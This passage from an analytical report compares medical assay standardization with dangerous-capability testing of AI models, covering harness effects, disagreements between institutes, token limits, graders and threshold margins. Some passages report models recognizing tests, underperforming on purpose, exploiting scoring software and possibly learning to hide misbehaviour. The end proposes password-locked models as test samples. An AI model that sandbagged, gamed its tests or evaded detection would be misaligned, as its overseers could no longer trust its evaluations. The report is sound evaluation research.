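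The human times are themselves uncertain. When METR described the suite in January, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR had estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). Its later analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest listed times are probably overestimates on average, just as high HbA1c results tend to be lower on a retest.

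Opus 4.6's horizon was 40% lower when measured only on private tasks, almost entirely because the model did very well on five public research-engineering tasks. METR suspects that the model is good at that kind of optimization problem. Memorized answers could also explain the results, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions, treat the tasks as a random sample of all the tasks it might have used. But METR gives every model the same suite, so if the suite happens to favor a model, that sampling error becomes a bias shared by everyone who uses the suite.

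### A harness that changed the score by 36 points

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and records its answers during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares two harnesses on one model. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by having a model work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and it does not measure any dangerous ability.

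The most widely quoted scores, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
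| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so Astra had less to work out again at each step. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it, so a smaller budget does not explain Astra's lower score with the Standard harness.

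The difference due to the harness ranges from 36 to 80 points depending on the reasoning setting, and would presumably differ for another model, so an evaluator could not correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

Here one evaluator used two methods. In July, OpenAI had made a similar comparison between its own harness and the official one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher once the harness kept its reasoning and compressed its conversations. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level past the first, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. The developer and the outside evaluator got very different results for the same model because they used different harnesses.

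People who compare scores across harnesses can badly misjudge progress. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so about 37 points of the apparent 92-point improvement came from changing the harness and the reasoning setting.

ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For a dangerous-capability threshold, the adapter result seems more important, since someone planning an attack would use whatever software worked best. But if an evaluator gives each model its own best harness, the scores are no longer on a common scale.

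### Three institutes test Llama

The clearest comparison between evaluators dates from October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results. One test used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and the other tested reading comprehension, including questions that the text did not answer (SQuAD 2.0).

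| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after joint debugging | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

In mathematics, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet Singapore recorded nearly three times as many wrong answers (10.1% against 3.6%). When the institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together, they traced the disagreement to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way their software extracted the final answer from its text. A model can solve a problem correctly and still get no credit because it ran out of space or phrased the answer in a way the software did not recognize.

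This kind of error is a bias, and the institutes could find and correct it like a calibration fault. The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, about twice their combined margin of error.

The reading test shows that elicitation affects scores. The British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama basic instructions, while the US institute asked it to reason first and spent extra time improving its prompts. The US institute's score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's, about 19 times the combined margin of error. Llama would have been above a cutoff of 80 in the US institute's test and below it in the other two.

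Debugging can't resolve that difference, because no institute made a mistake. The institutes thought the right amount of prompt engineering depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to find out whether a model could be dangerous, the highest score is usually the most informative, as long as the prompts didn't give away any answers.

These were ordinary academic tests, and the network acknowledged that models had probably saturated the two in the table. The exercise shows that careful evaluators can disagree by five to ten points on a simple test. The disagreement could well be larger for long hacking tasks, where the evaluator also has to choose tools, budgets and a harness.

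### One model, separate tests

When two organizations have tested the same model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, their results usually don't allow such a comparison, because each used its own tests. In late 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They write that they ran "separate but complementary tests" in their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. Dividing the work this way is sensible when access to a model is brief, but it means that neither institute was checking the other's scores.

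In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests to evaluate the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models with some external safeguards turned off. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Anthropic's models. Most of Anthropic's tests examined what models tend to do, such as flattering users or helping with misuse, but some measured the ability to undermine oversight.

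According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse. The joint exercise was useful because an outside tester can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. But it cannot show how far the two companies would disagree, because Anthropic's score for o3 on an Anthropic test and OpenAI's score for o3 on an OpenAI test have no common unit.

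Cyber evaluations have the same gap. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed an AISI test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Nobody can convert that result into a score on ExploitBench or on the attacks that OpenAI's experts carried out with Astra. Irregular and OpenAI also chose different targets for Astra, so the difference in their findings about hardened systems may not reflect how well either of them tested.

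Direct comparisons may become harder. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports in September that AISI would not get access to the companies' new models. Meanwhile, the network of institutes has worked on common methods. UK AISI (2026) announced its best-practice document in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), published under the network's new name, includes guidance on defining objectives and selecting tests.

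### What more attempts would fix

The network's third joint exercise came closer to measuring how individual settings affect a test of dangerous ability. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks. The three bodies agreed on a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time, so the results compare methods rather than institutes.

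On Intercode, the easier set of 79 tasks, the models' scores varied randomly from one pass to the next, with a standard deviation of up to 5.5 percentage points. If the passes are independent, averaging ten of them reduces that to about 1.7 points. The investigators found that most of the benefit came from the first five passes.

The number of attempts can also bias the score, depending on how the evaluator counts them. Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts and failed them in others, and its average success rate was about 56%. If it solved those 45 tasks half the time on average, an evaluator who counted a task as solved after at least one success in ten attempts would report about 85%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can retry without getting caught and needs only one success. A defender who wants to know how reliable the model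 is would look at the average.

A limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, can only lower a score. Doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks. It mostly repeated itself when given more tokens. The investigators caution that a more capable model might use the extra tokens well. An evaluator who chose the limit by testing Model E could underestimate such a model every time.

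Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by about 39% but made little difference to Model F. (The report's summary reverses the two models.) Two evaluators who chose different temperatures could therefore get similar scores for Model F but very different scores for Model E. More elaborate prompts did not help either model. With them, Model E's score on Intercode fell from 67.5% to about 62%, although the main statistical analysis found no significant effect of prompts overall.

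Some failures had little to do with the models. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test environment blocked, and both models failed it all ten times. A search for such faults found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so those percentages overstate how many failures the faults caused. Still, a fault like this lowers the score in every run until someone reads the transcripts and finds it.

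The grader can also introduce bias. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two language models judged what the tested models had done, and people checked the verdicts. On the leak tasks in Hindi, one judge disagreed with the human graders in 25% of cases and the other in 52%. Both tended to be more lenient than the humans on the Hindi tasks. An evaluator who used either judge instead of people would have reported the same models as safer.

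Evaluators may also test different versions of a model that the public knows by one name. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version. If only one of two evaluators gets a version that refuses dangerous requests, the refusals can bias that evaluator's score downwards, as they did on Astra's biology tests.

When a model recognizes a test, its score is harder to correct because it could be too low or too high. The model might hold back, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to underperform, or look for the scoring software and exploit it. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and the Singaporean team saw some models work out that they were in a simulation. If a model recognizes a test every time and responds the same way, its results will be consistent but wrong. A second evaluator helps only if the model doesn't also recognize that evaluator's test.

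METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

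## Where the medical parallel holds and where it fails

An HbA1c assay and a test of an AI model's hacking ability both produce a number that people compare with a cutpoint. The table compares cholesterol and HbA1c tests with AI evaluation on the factors that determine whether a cutpoint can mean the same thing everywhere.

| | Cholesterol | HbA1c | Dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | The concentration of one molecule | The share of haemoglobin with glucose attached | How well a model can do something harmful, or help a person do it |
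| Reference method | Abell-Kendall | One trial's assay, later an international method | None |
| Same sample for every evaluator? | Yes, but processing can distort it | Yes, with the same caution | Yes for models that anyone can download, otherwise only if the developer agrees |
| Outcome data behind the cutpoint | Coronary deaths among about 361,000 men | Retinopathy in studies of about 28,000 people | None for biological weapons, some for cybercrime |
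| Likelier direction of error | Either | Either, though too high in England in 2024 | Too low |
| How fast the measured thing changes | About 6% from day to day in one person | About 2 to 4% in one person | A new model can be far more capable within months |

### What carries over

A cutoff has no common meaning if evaluators' scores differ systematically. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compared three institutes' reading tests of Llama, the model would have passed a cutoff of 80 in one country and failed it in the other two. The same problem arises when two laboratories report one blood sample as 6.3% and 6.6% HbA1c.

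The harm also falls on cases near the line. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measures how much a model improves the laboratory protocols that people write. Anthropic set the cutoff in advance at a twofold improvement. Claude Opus 4 achieved 1.82 times and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 1.97 times. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. A slightly more generous grader could have put Opus 4.5 over the line, but would not have changed the result for a model at 1.2.

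*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that repeating a flawed measurement doesn't help, which is true in both medicine and AI. Singapore's institute could have run its mathematics test on Llama a hundred times, and the token limit and answer-extraction software would still have lowered the score by about six points.

### No reference value

A blood sample has a definite cholesterol or HbA1c level, however badly a laboratory measures it, but a model's hacking ability depends on the tasks, the tools and the budget. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually want to know the best performance anyone could get from the model, and they can never be sure they have reached it. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points.

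AI safety benchmarks typically treat the output of an automated labeller or a language model judge as the truth, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). Only 38% of the benchmarks reviewed in the paper explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

The history of HbA1c suggests a partial way to make AI capability scores comparable. Its first American reference method was simply the assay used in a trial that had recorded patients' outcomes. AI evaluators could also agree on one harness, budget and set of tasks, and treat the results as the reference scale, which would make their scores comparable. But no AI scale has been linked to outcomes, so evaluators would still not know which score is dangerous, and a better harness could make the scale obsolete within months.

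### No counterpart to the retinopathy data

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a threshold for biological weapons from expected harm and concluded that they could not. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6$$

Each *p* is the chance of completing a stage after completing all the earlier ones. Existing tests mostly cover the first stage and parts of the third. If an AI model raises the first probability from 50% to 100%, and the other five multiply to 1 in 1,000, the chance of a successful attack rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Nobody has the data to estimate those five probabilities, because sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened. The paper says the risk model "cannot be back-tested against outcomes that do not exist".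 It also warns that laboratory automation is already weakening the physical barriers in the later stages, so even a good estimate would go out of date.

Cybercrime is closer to the medical case because attacks are frequent and victims record losses. One estimate in the paper is that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. These figures measure different things and neither is linked to test scores, but analysts can still use loss data to check whether they predicted too much or too little AI-assisted crime.

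Randomized trials could provide an intermediate kind of evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for studies that randomly give some participants access to AI and measure the effect on what they can do. According to the paper, decisions about thresholds cannot rest on underpowered studies. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%. Even a study of that size would measure success at a laboratory exercise rather than in an attack.

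### Missed dangers and recognized tests

The English analyser read too high, so doctors diagnosed diabetes in people who did not have it. Weak elicitation instead lowers AI scores, so evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model lacks.

Scores can also come out too high. NAAIMES warns that models search for benchmark answers online or have seen the questions in training, and that evaluators often tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. It suggests reserving 20 to 30% of the questions for the final test. An evaluator who reads the transcripts has a fair chance of noticing that a model cheated, but won't find any sign of an ability that nobody drew out.

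The medical parallel fails when an AI model recognizes that it is being tested, which a blood sample cannot do. In Anthropic's protocol trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues think this could be chance, but the newer model may also have recognized the trial and underperformed. NAAIMES adds that a model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it.

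### Proposals from metrology

Several recent works criticize AI evaluation for ignoring metrology, the science of measurement. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the field to a "wild-west" of practices that share no common measure, and calls for a formal theory with agreed standards. *Reality Check* (2025) looks to metrology for ways to estimate uncertainty from both random and systematic error. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the parallel directly, treating reference cases as calibration standards and periodic re-evaluation as recalibration. This approach works well for medical AI, where experts can often supply the right answer to a reference case, but they can't supply the right value for a model's overall ability to help with a weapon.

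Nobody can trace a score to a standard without knowing how the evaluator obtained it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic details needed to reproduce the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks evaluators who use an automated grader to state how well it agreed with another grader, or to explain why they did not check.

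The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the definitive method for measuring cholesterol, has begun similar work on AI. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on NIST AI 800-2, a draft voluntary guide to choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. NIST AI 800-3 applies a statistical model to 22 language models' results on three benchmarks to separate the sources of variation in their scores, much as chemists separate variation in a laboratory's measurements from variation within a patient. This gives a better estimate of random error, but it cannot reveal a fault that affects every run.

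NIST also planned to start testing models itself in summer 2026. According to NIST's *FAQs*, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them all on the same hidden data with the same metrics. Only one laboratory runs these tests, so evaluators cannot disagree. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and NIST cautions that scores may not carry over to new data and tasks. NIST's overview (2026) describes the programme as still in its initial phase.

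### Agree on measurement first

Anterola and colleagues want all developers to accept a common minimum threshold and a shared procedure for measuring it. They argue that if outsiders cannot compare companies' thresholds, a company can choose a weak one, claim the same commitment as its competitors and pressure them to follow.

Similar wording is not enough to standardize a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their lower biological thresholds in much the same terms, but in April 2026 Anthropic wrote of its own that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It also conceded that many models already met its upper threshold as literally worded, and it revised that threshold the following month. Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a number for biology until there is better evidence.

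The history of HbA1c supports this position. In the 1990s, results differed too widely between laboratories for a 6.5% cutpoint to be much use. Experts adopted the cutpoint after American assays had converged, and WHO still recommended it only if assays were standardized.

However, waiting did less harm in diabetes than it would in AI. Doctors could use glucose tests in the meantime, whereas AI evaluators have no established test to fall back on. HbA1c was also the same substance in 2010 as in 1997, while AI models can change substantially within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra did far better than Sol on Irregular's hacking challenges. Despite the refusals, doctors still used HbA1c for diagnosis without a common cutpoint, much as AI developers go ahead without one now.

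### Set thresholds now and leave a margin

The cholesterol programme published its cutpoints first and its accuracy goals afterwards. AI developers took a similar course when they agreed, in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI acted on a threshold despite poor measurement. It treated GPT-5 as having met its High biological threshold, while saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had.

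The best argument for this approach is that one error is so much more harmful than the other. A developer loses time and customers through unnecessary safeguards, while a missed ability could lead to many deaths. Safety margins can also give developers a reason to measure better. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) predicts that better metrology will reduce the need for large margins. If a developer had to keep a wide margin until it showed that its tests were accurate, it could remove extra safeguards from some of its models by improving the tests.

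The size of the margin follows from the errors. Suppose weak elicitation lowers an evaluator's scores by *b* points on average, and random error has a standard deviation of *s*. To catch 95% of the models whose true score is exactly at the cutoff, the evaluator has to act at scores lower than the cutoff by

$$m = b + 1.645\,s$$

With *b* = 10 and *s* = 5, the margin is about 18 points, so a cutoff of 50% becomes 32%. If better elicitation removed the bias, the margin would fall to about 8 points.

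A margin can compensate for one evaluator's known bias, but the same margin does not suit another evaluator, and margins do not make different evaluators' scores comparable. Suppose a model has a true score of 35%, well below the 50% cutoff. Using the 32% line, the evaluator in the example would flag it about one time in twelve, while an evaluator with no elicitation bias would flag it nearly three times in four.

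The history of cholesterol testing is weaker support for setting AI capability thresholds early than the order of events suggests, because laboratories' results had mostly converged before the cutpoints appeared. Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities have not converged in this way, and nobody knows how far apart their results are. The cholesterol programme also had the support of CDC's reference network. NAAIMES publishes guidance for AI evaluators, but guidance is a much weaker tool than a reference network. Unless someone is responsible for bringing evaluators into agreement, early thresholds could stay incomparable for a long time.

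### Judge the whole case for safety

Anthropic has leaned towards a third approach, an overall assessment of risk. In an earlier version of its policy, it wrote that for abilities whose danger was still unclear, "Instead of prespecifying particular thresholds and safeguards today, we will conduct ongoing assessments" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Cyberattacks were one such ability. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 without ever having set a threshold, but it still tests its models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

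Anterola and colleagues' model of expected harm shows why a score may deserve less weight. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

$$E[H] = s_r \times N \times P \times h$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that one succeeds, *h* the harm from a success, and *s*ᵣ the effect of how the developer releases the model, with ordinary public access set at 1. A capability test mainly helps estimate *P*. If letting anyone download a model would triple the harm, a 10% error in *P* matters far less than the decision to allow downloads.

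Other papers make related criticisms without proposing to abandon thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors, such as who the likely attackers are, and that developers measure added risk from different baselines. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that a company comparing each new model with existing ones can come to accept steadily growing danger as normal progress. It proposes Bayesian networks, which combine uncertain evidence from several sources into a probability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third parties to assess companies' safety and security practices, and notes that some models may be dangerous in one field despite scoring poorly on general tests.

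Cardiology moved in this direction when it replaced categories of total cholesterol with an estimate of ten-year risk, which still requires an accurate cholesterol result. Researchers had decades of follow-up on patients, so they could detect that the older equations overestimated risk and replace them. An AI developer could make an equally large error in its argument about biological weapons and never learn of it. The approach is therefore most credible for cyberattacks, whose results are visible, and least credible for biological weapons, where decisions have to rely more on precaution. Outsiders also find it easier to check whether a score passed a cutoff than whether a company weighed a dozen considerations fairly.

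### Confirmation by an independent method

A diabetes diagnosis requires two abnormal results. Copying this rule directly would make AI evaluation worse, because the rule guards against false diagnoses rather than missed ones. In the example below, each of two independent tests misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
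|---|---|---|
| One test only | 30% | 10% |
| Flag a model if both tests are positive | 51% | 1% |
| Flag a model if either test is positive | 9% | 19% |

For AI, then, two methods should have to agree before a developer clears a model.

The main objection is that the methods may not be independent. If a model recognizes both tests, or both evaluators use the same weak harness, the tests will miss the same models and the 9% will rise back towards 30%. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing methods that fail in different ways, as glucose and HbA1c tests do. An automated test and a trial with human participants are a reasonable pair.

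Time is another constraint. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one developer, and none had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. But five of the nine examined biological risks in some form, so a second method would not always require another tester. The testers would mainly have to agree in advance on which results count as a pass.

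### A grey zone around the cutpoint

A band below an AI cutoff, like borderline cholesterol or pre-diabetes, could require interim safeguards and further tests.

A borderline band for AI capabilities could end up containing every advanced model. OpenAI already plans as though any new model could reach its High cyber threshold, and if testers cannot say how much ability they might be missing, the band has no lower limit. The borderline cholesterol band was also crowded, but it was useful because guidelines specified what doctors should do next and when to test again. An AI band would need similar instructions and a deadline. Regulators could set its width from the measured disagreement between evaluators, so that it narrows as evaluators improve.

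### Error limits from tolerable misclassification

The College of American Pathologists calculated how many people a given error in cholesterol would misclassify. There are too few advanced AI models for a similar calculation, but a regulator could decide what chance it will accept of clearing a dangerous one. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance for a model whose true score is 10 points over the cutoff. Under the margin formula, the bias *b* plus 1.645 times the random error *s* can then be at most 10 points. If the random error is 3 points, the bias can be no more than about 5. The regulator should also limit the bias separately, because limits on total error let precise cholesterol and HbA1c assays pass with a large bias.

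Without a reference value, though, nobody can calculate an evaluator's bias. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes minimum levels of reliability for AI evaluations but warns that they may become "compliance checkboxes", since a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. It cites the case of three psychiatrists who rated the safety of language models' responses on mental health. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The paper recommends defining more clearly what the raters are judging.

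A limit on error would still be useful, because evaluators can sometimes show that one of them has exceeded it. The American and British reading scores for Llama were 9.4 points apart, so whatever the true value was, at least one score was wrong by 4.7 points or more. Matching scores are weaker evidence of accuracy, because two evaluators can share the same bias.

### Shared test samples

Of the medical safeguards, AI evaluators have come closest to copying external quality assessment. Seah and colleagues describe the international network's third joint exercise, in which three evaluators tested the same two models, starting with identical settings. The first exercise had already exposed Singapore's scoring fault, which none of the three institutes could have seen from its own result alone.

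One cholesterol survey in the 1980s had results from 5,000 laboratories, but few AI institutes are in a position to act as laboratories by running the models themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of all ten members in the network's three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. For the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and annotated results in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

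The samples may also give misleading results. Freeze-dried serum made some accurate analysers look biased, and an open model may respond to an evaluator's settings differently from the closed models that matter most. Even copies of one model can differ, because some hosting companies compress it or reduce the amount of text it can handle. NAAIMES advises evaluators to look for such faults by comparing a few results with the developer's published scores. That is sensible, but if the developer's elicitation was weak, an evaluator who adjusts a test until its results match the published scores will copy the error. English laboratories copied errors in this way when they compared their results with the average for their own analyser.

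Organizers could avoid this by using samples whose answers they already know. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) does this for AI systems that check scientific work, giving them material with known faults and a verified correct version. In a chemistry demonstration, the system missed two faults at first and found them when a follow-up request invoked an authority. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct version. This was a single run, so it illustrates the method but does not establish an error rate.

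For capability tests, an organizer could train a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password, then send it to evaluators without telling them the password. The organizer would know how well the model can do, so the shortfall in each evaluator's score would measure that evaluator's elicitation bias. A deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to elicit than one that testers have overlooked, so these results would need the same caution as those from freeze-dried serum.
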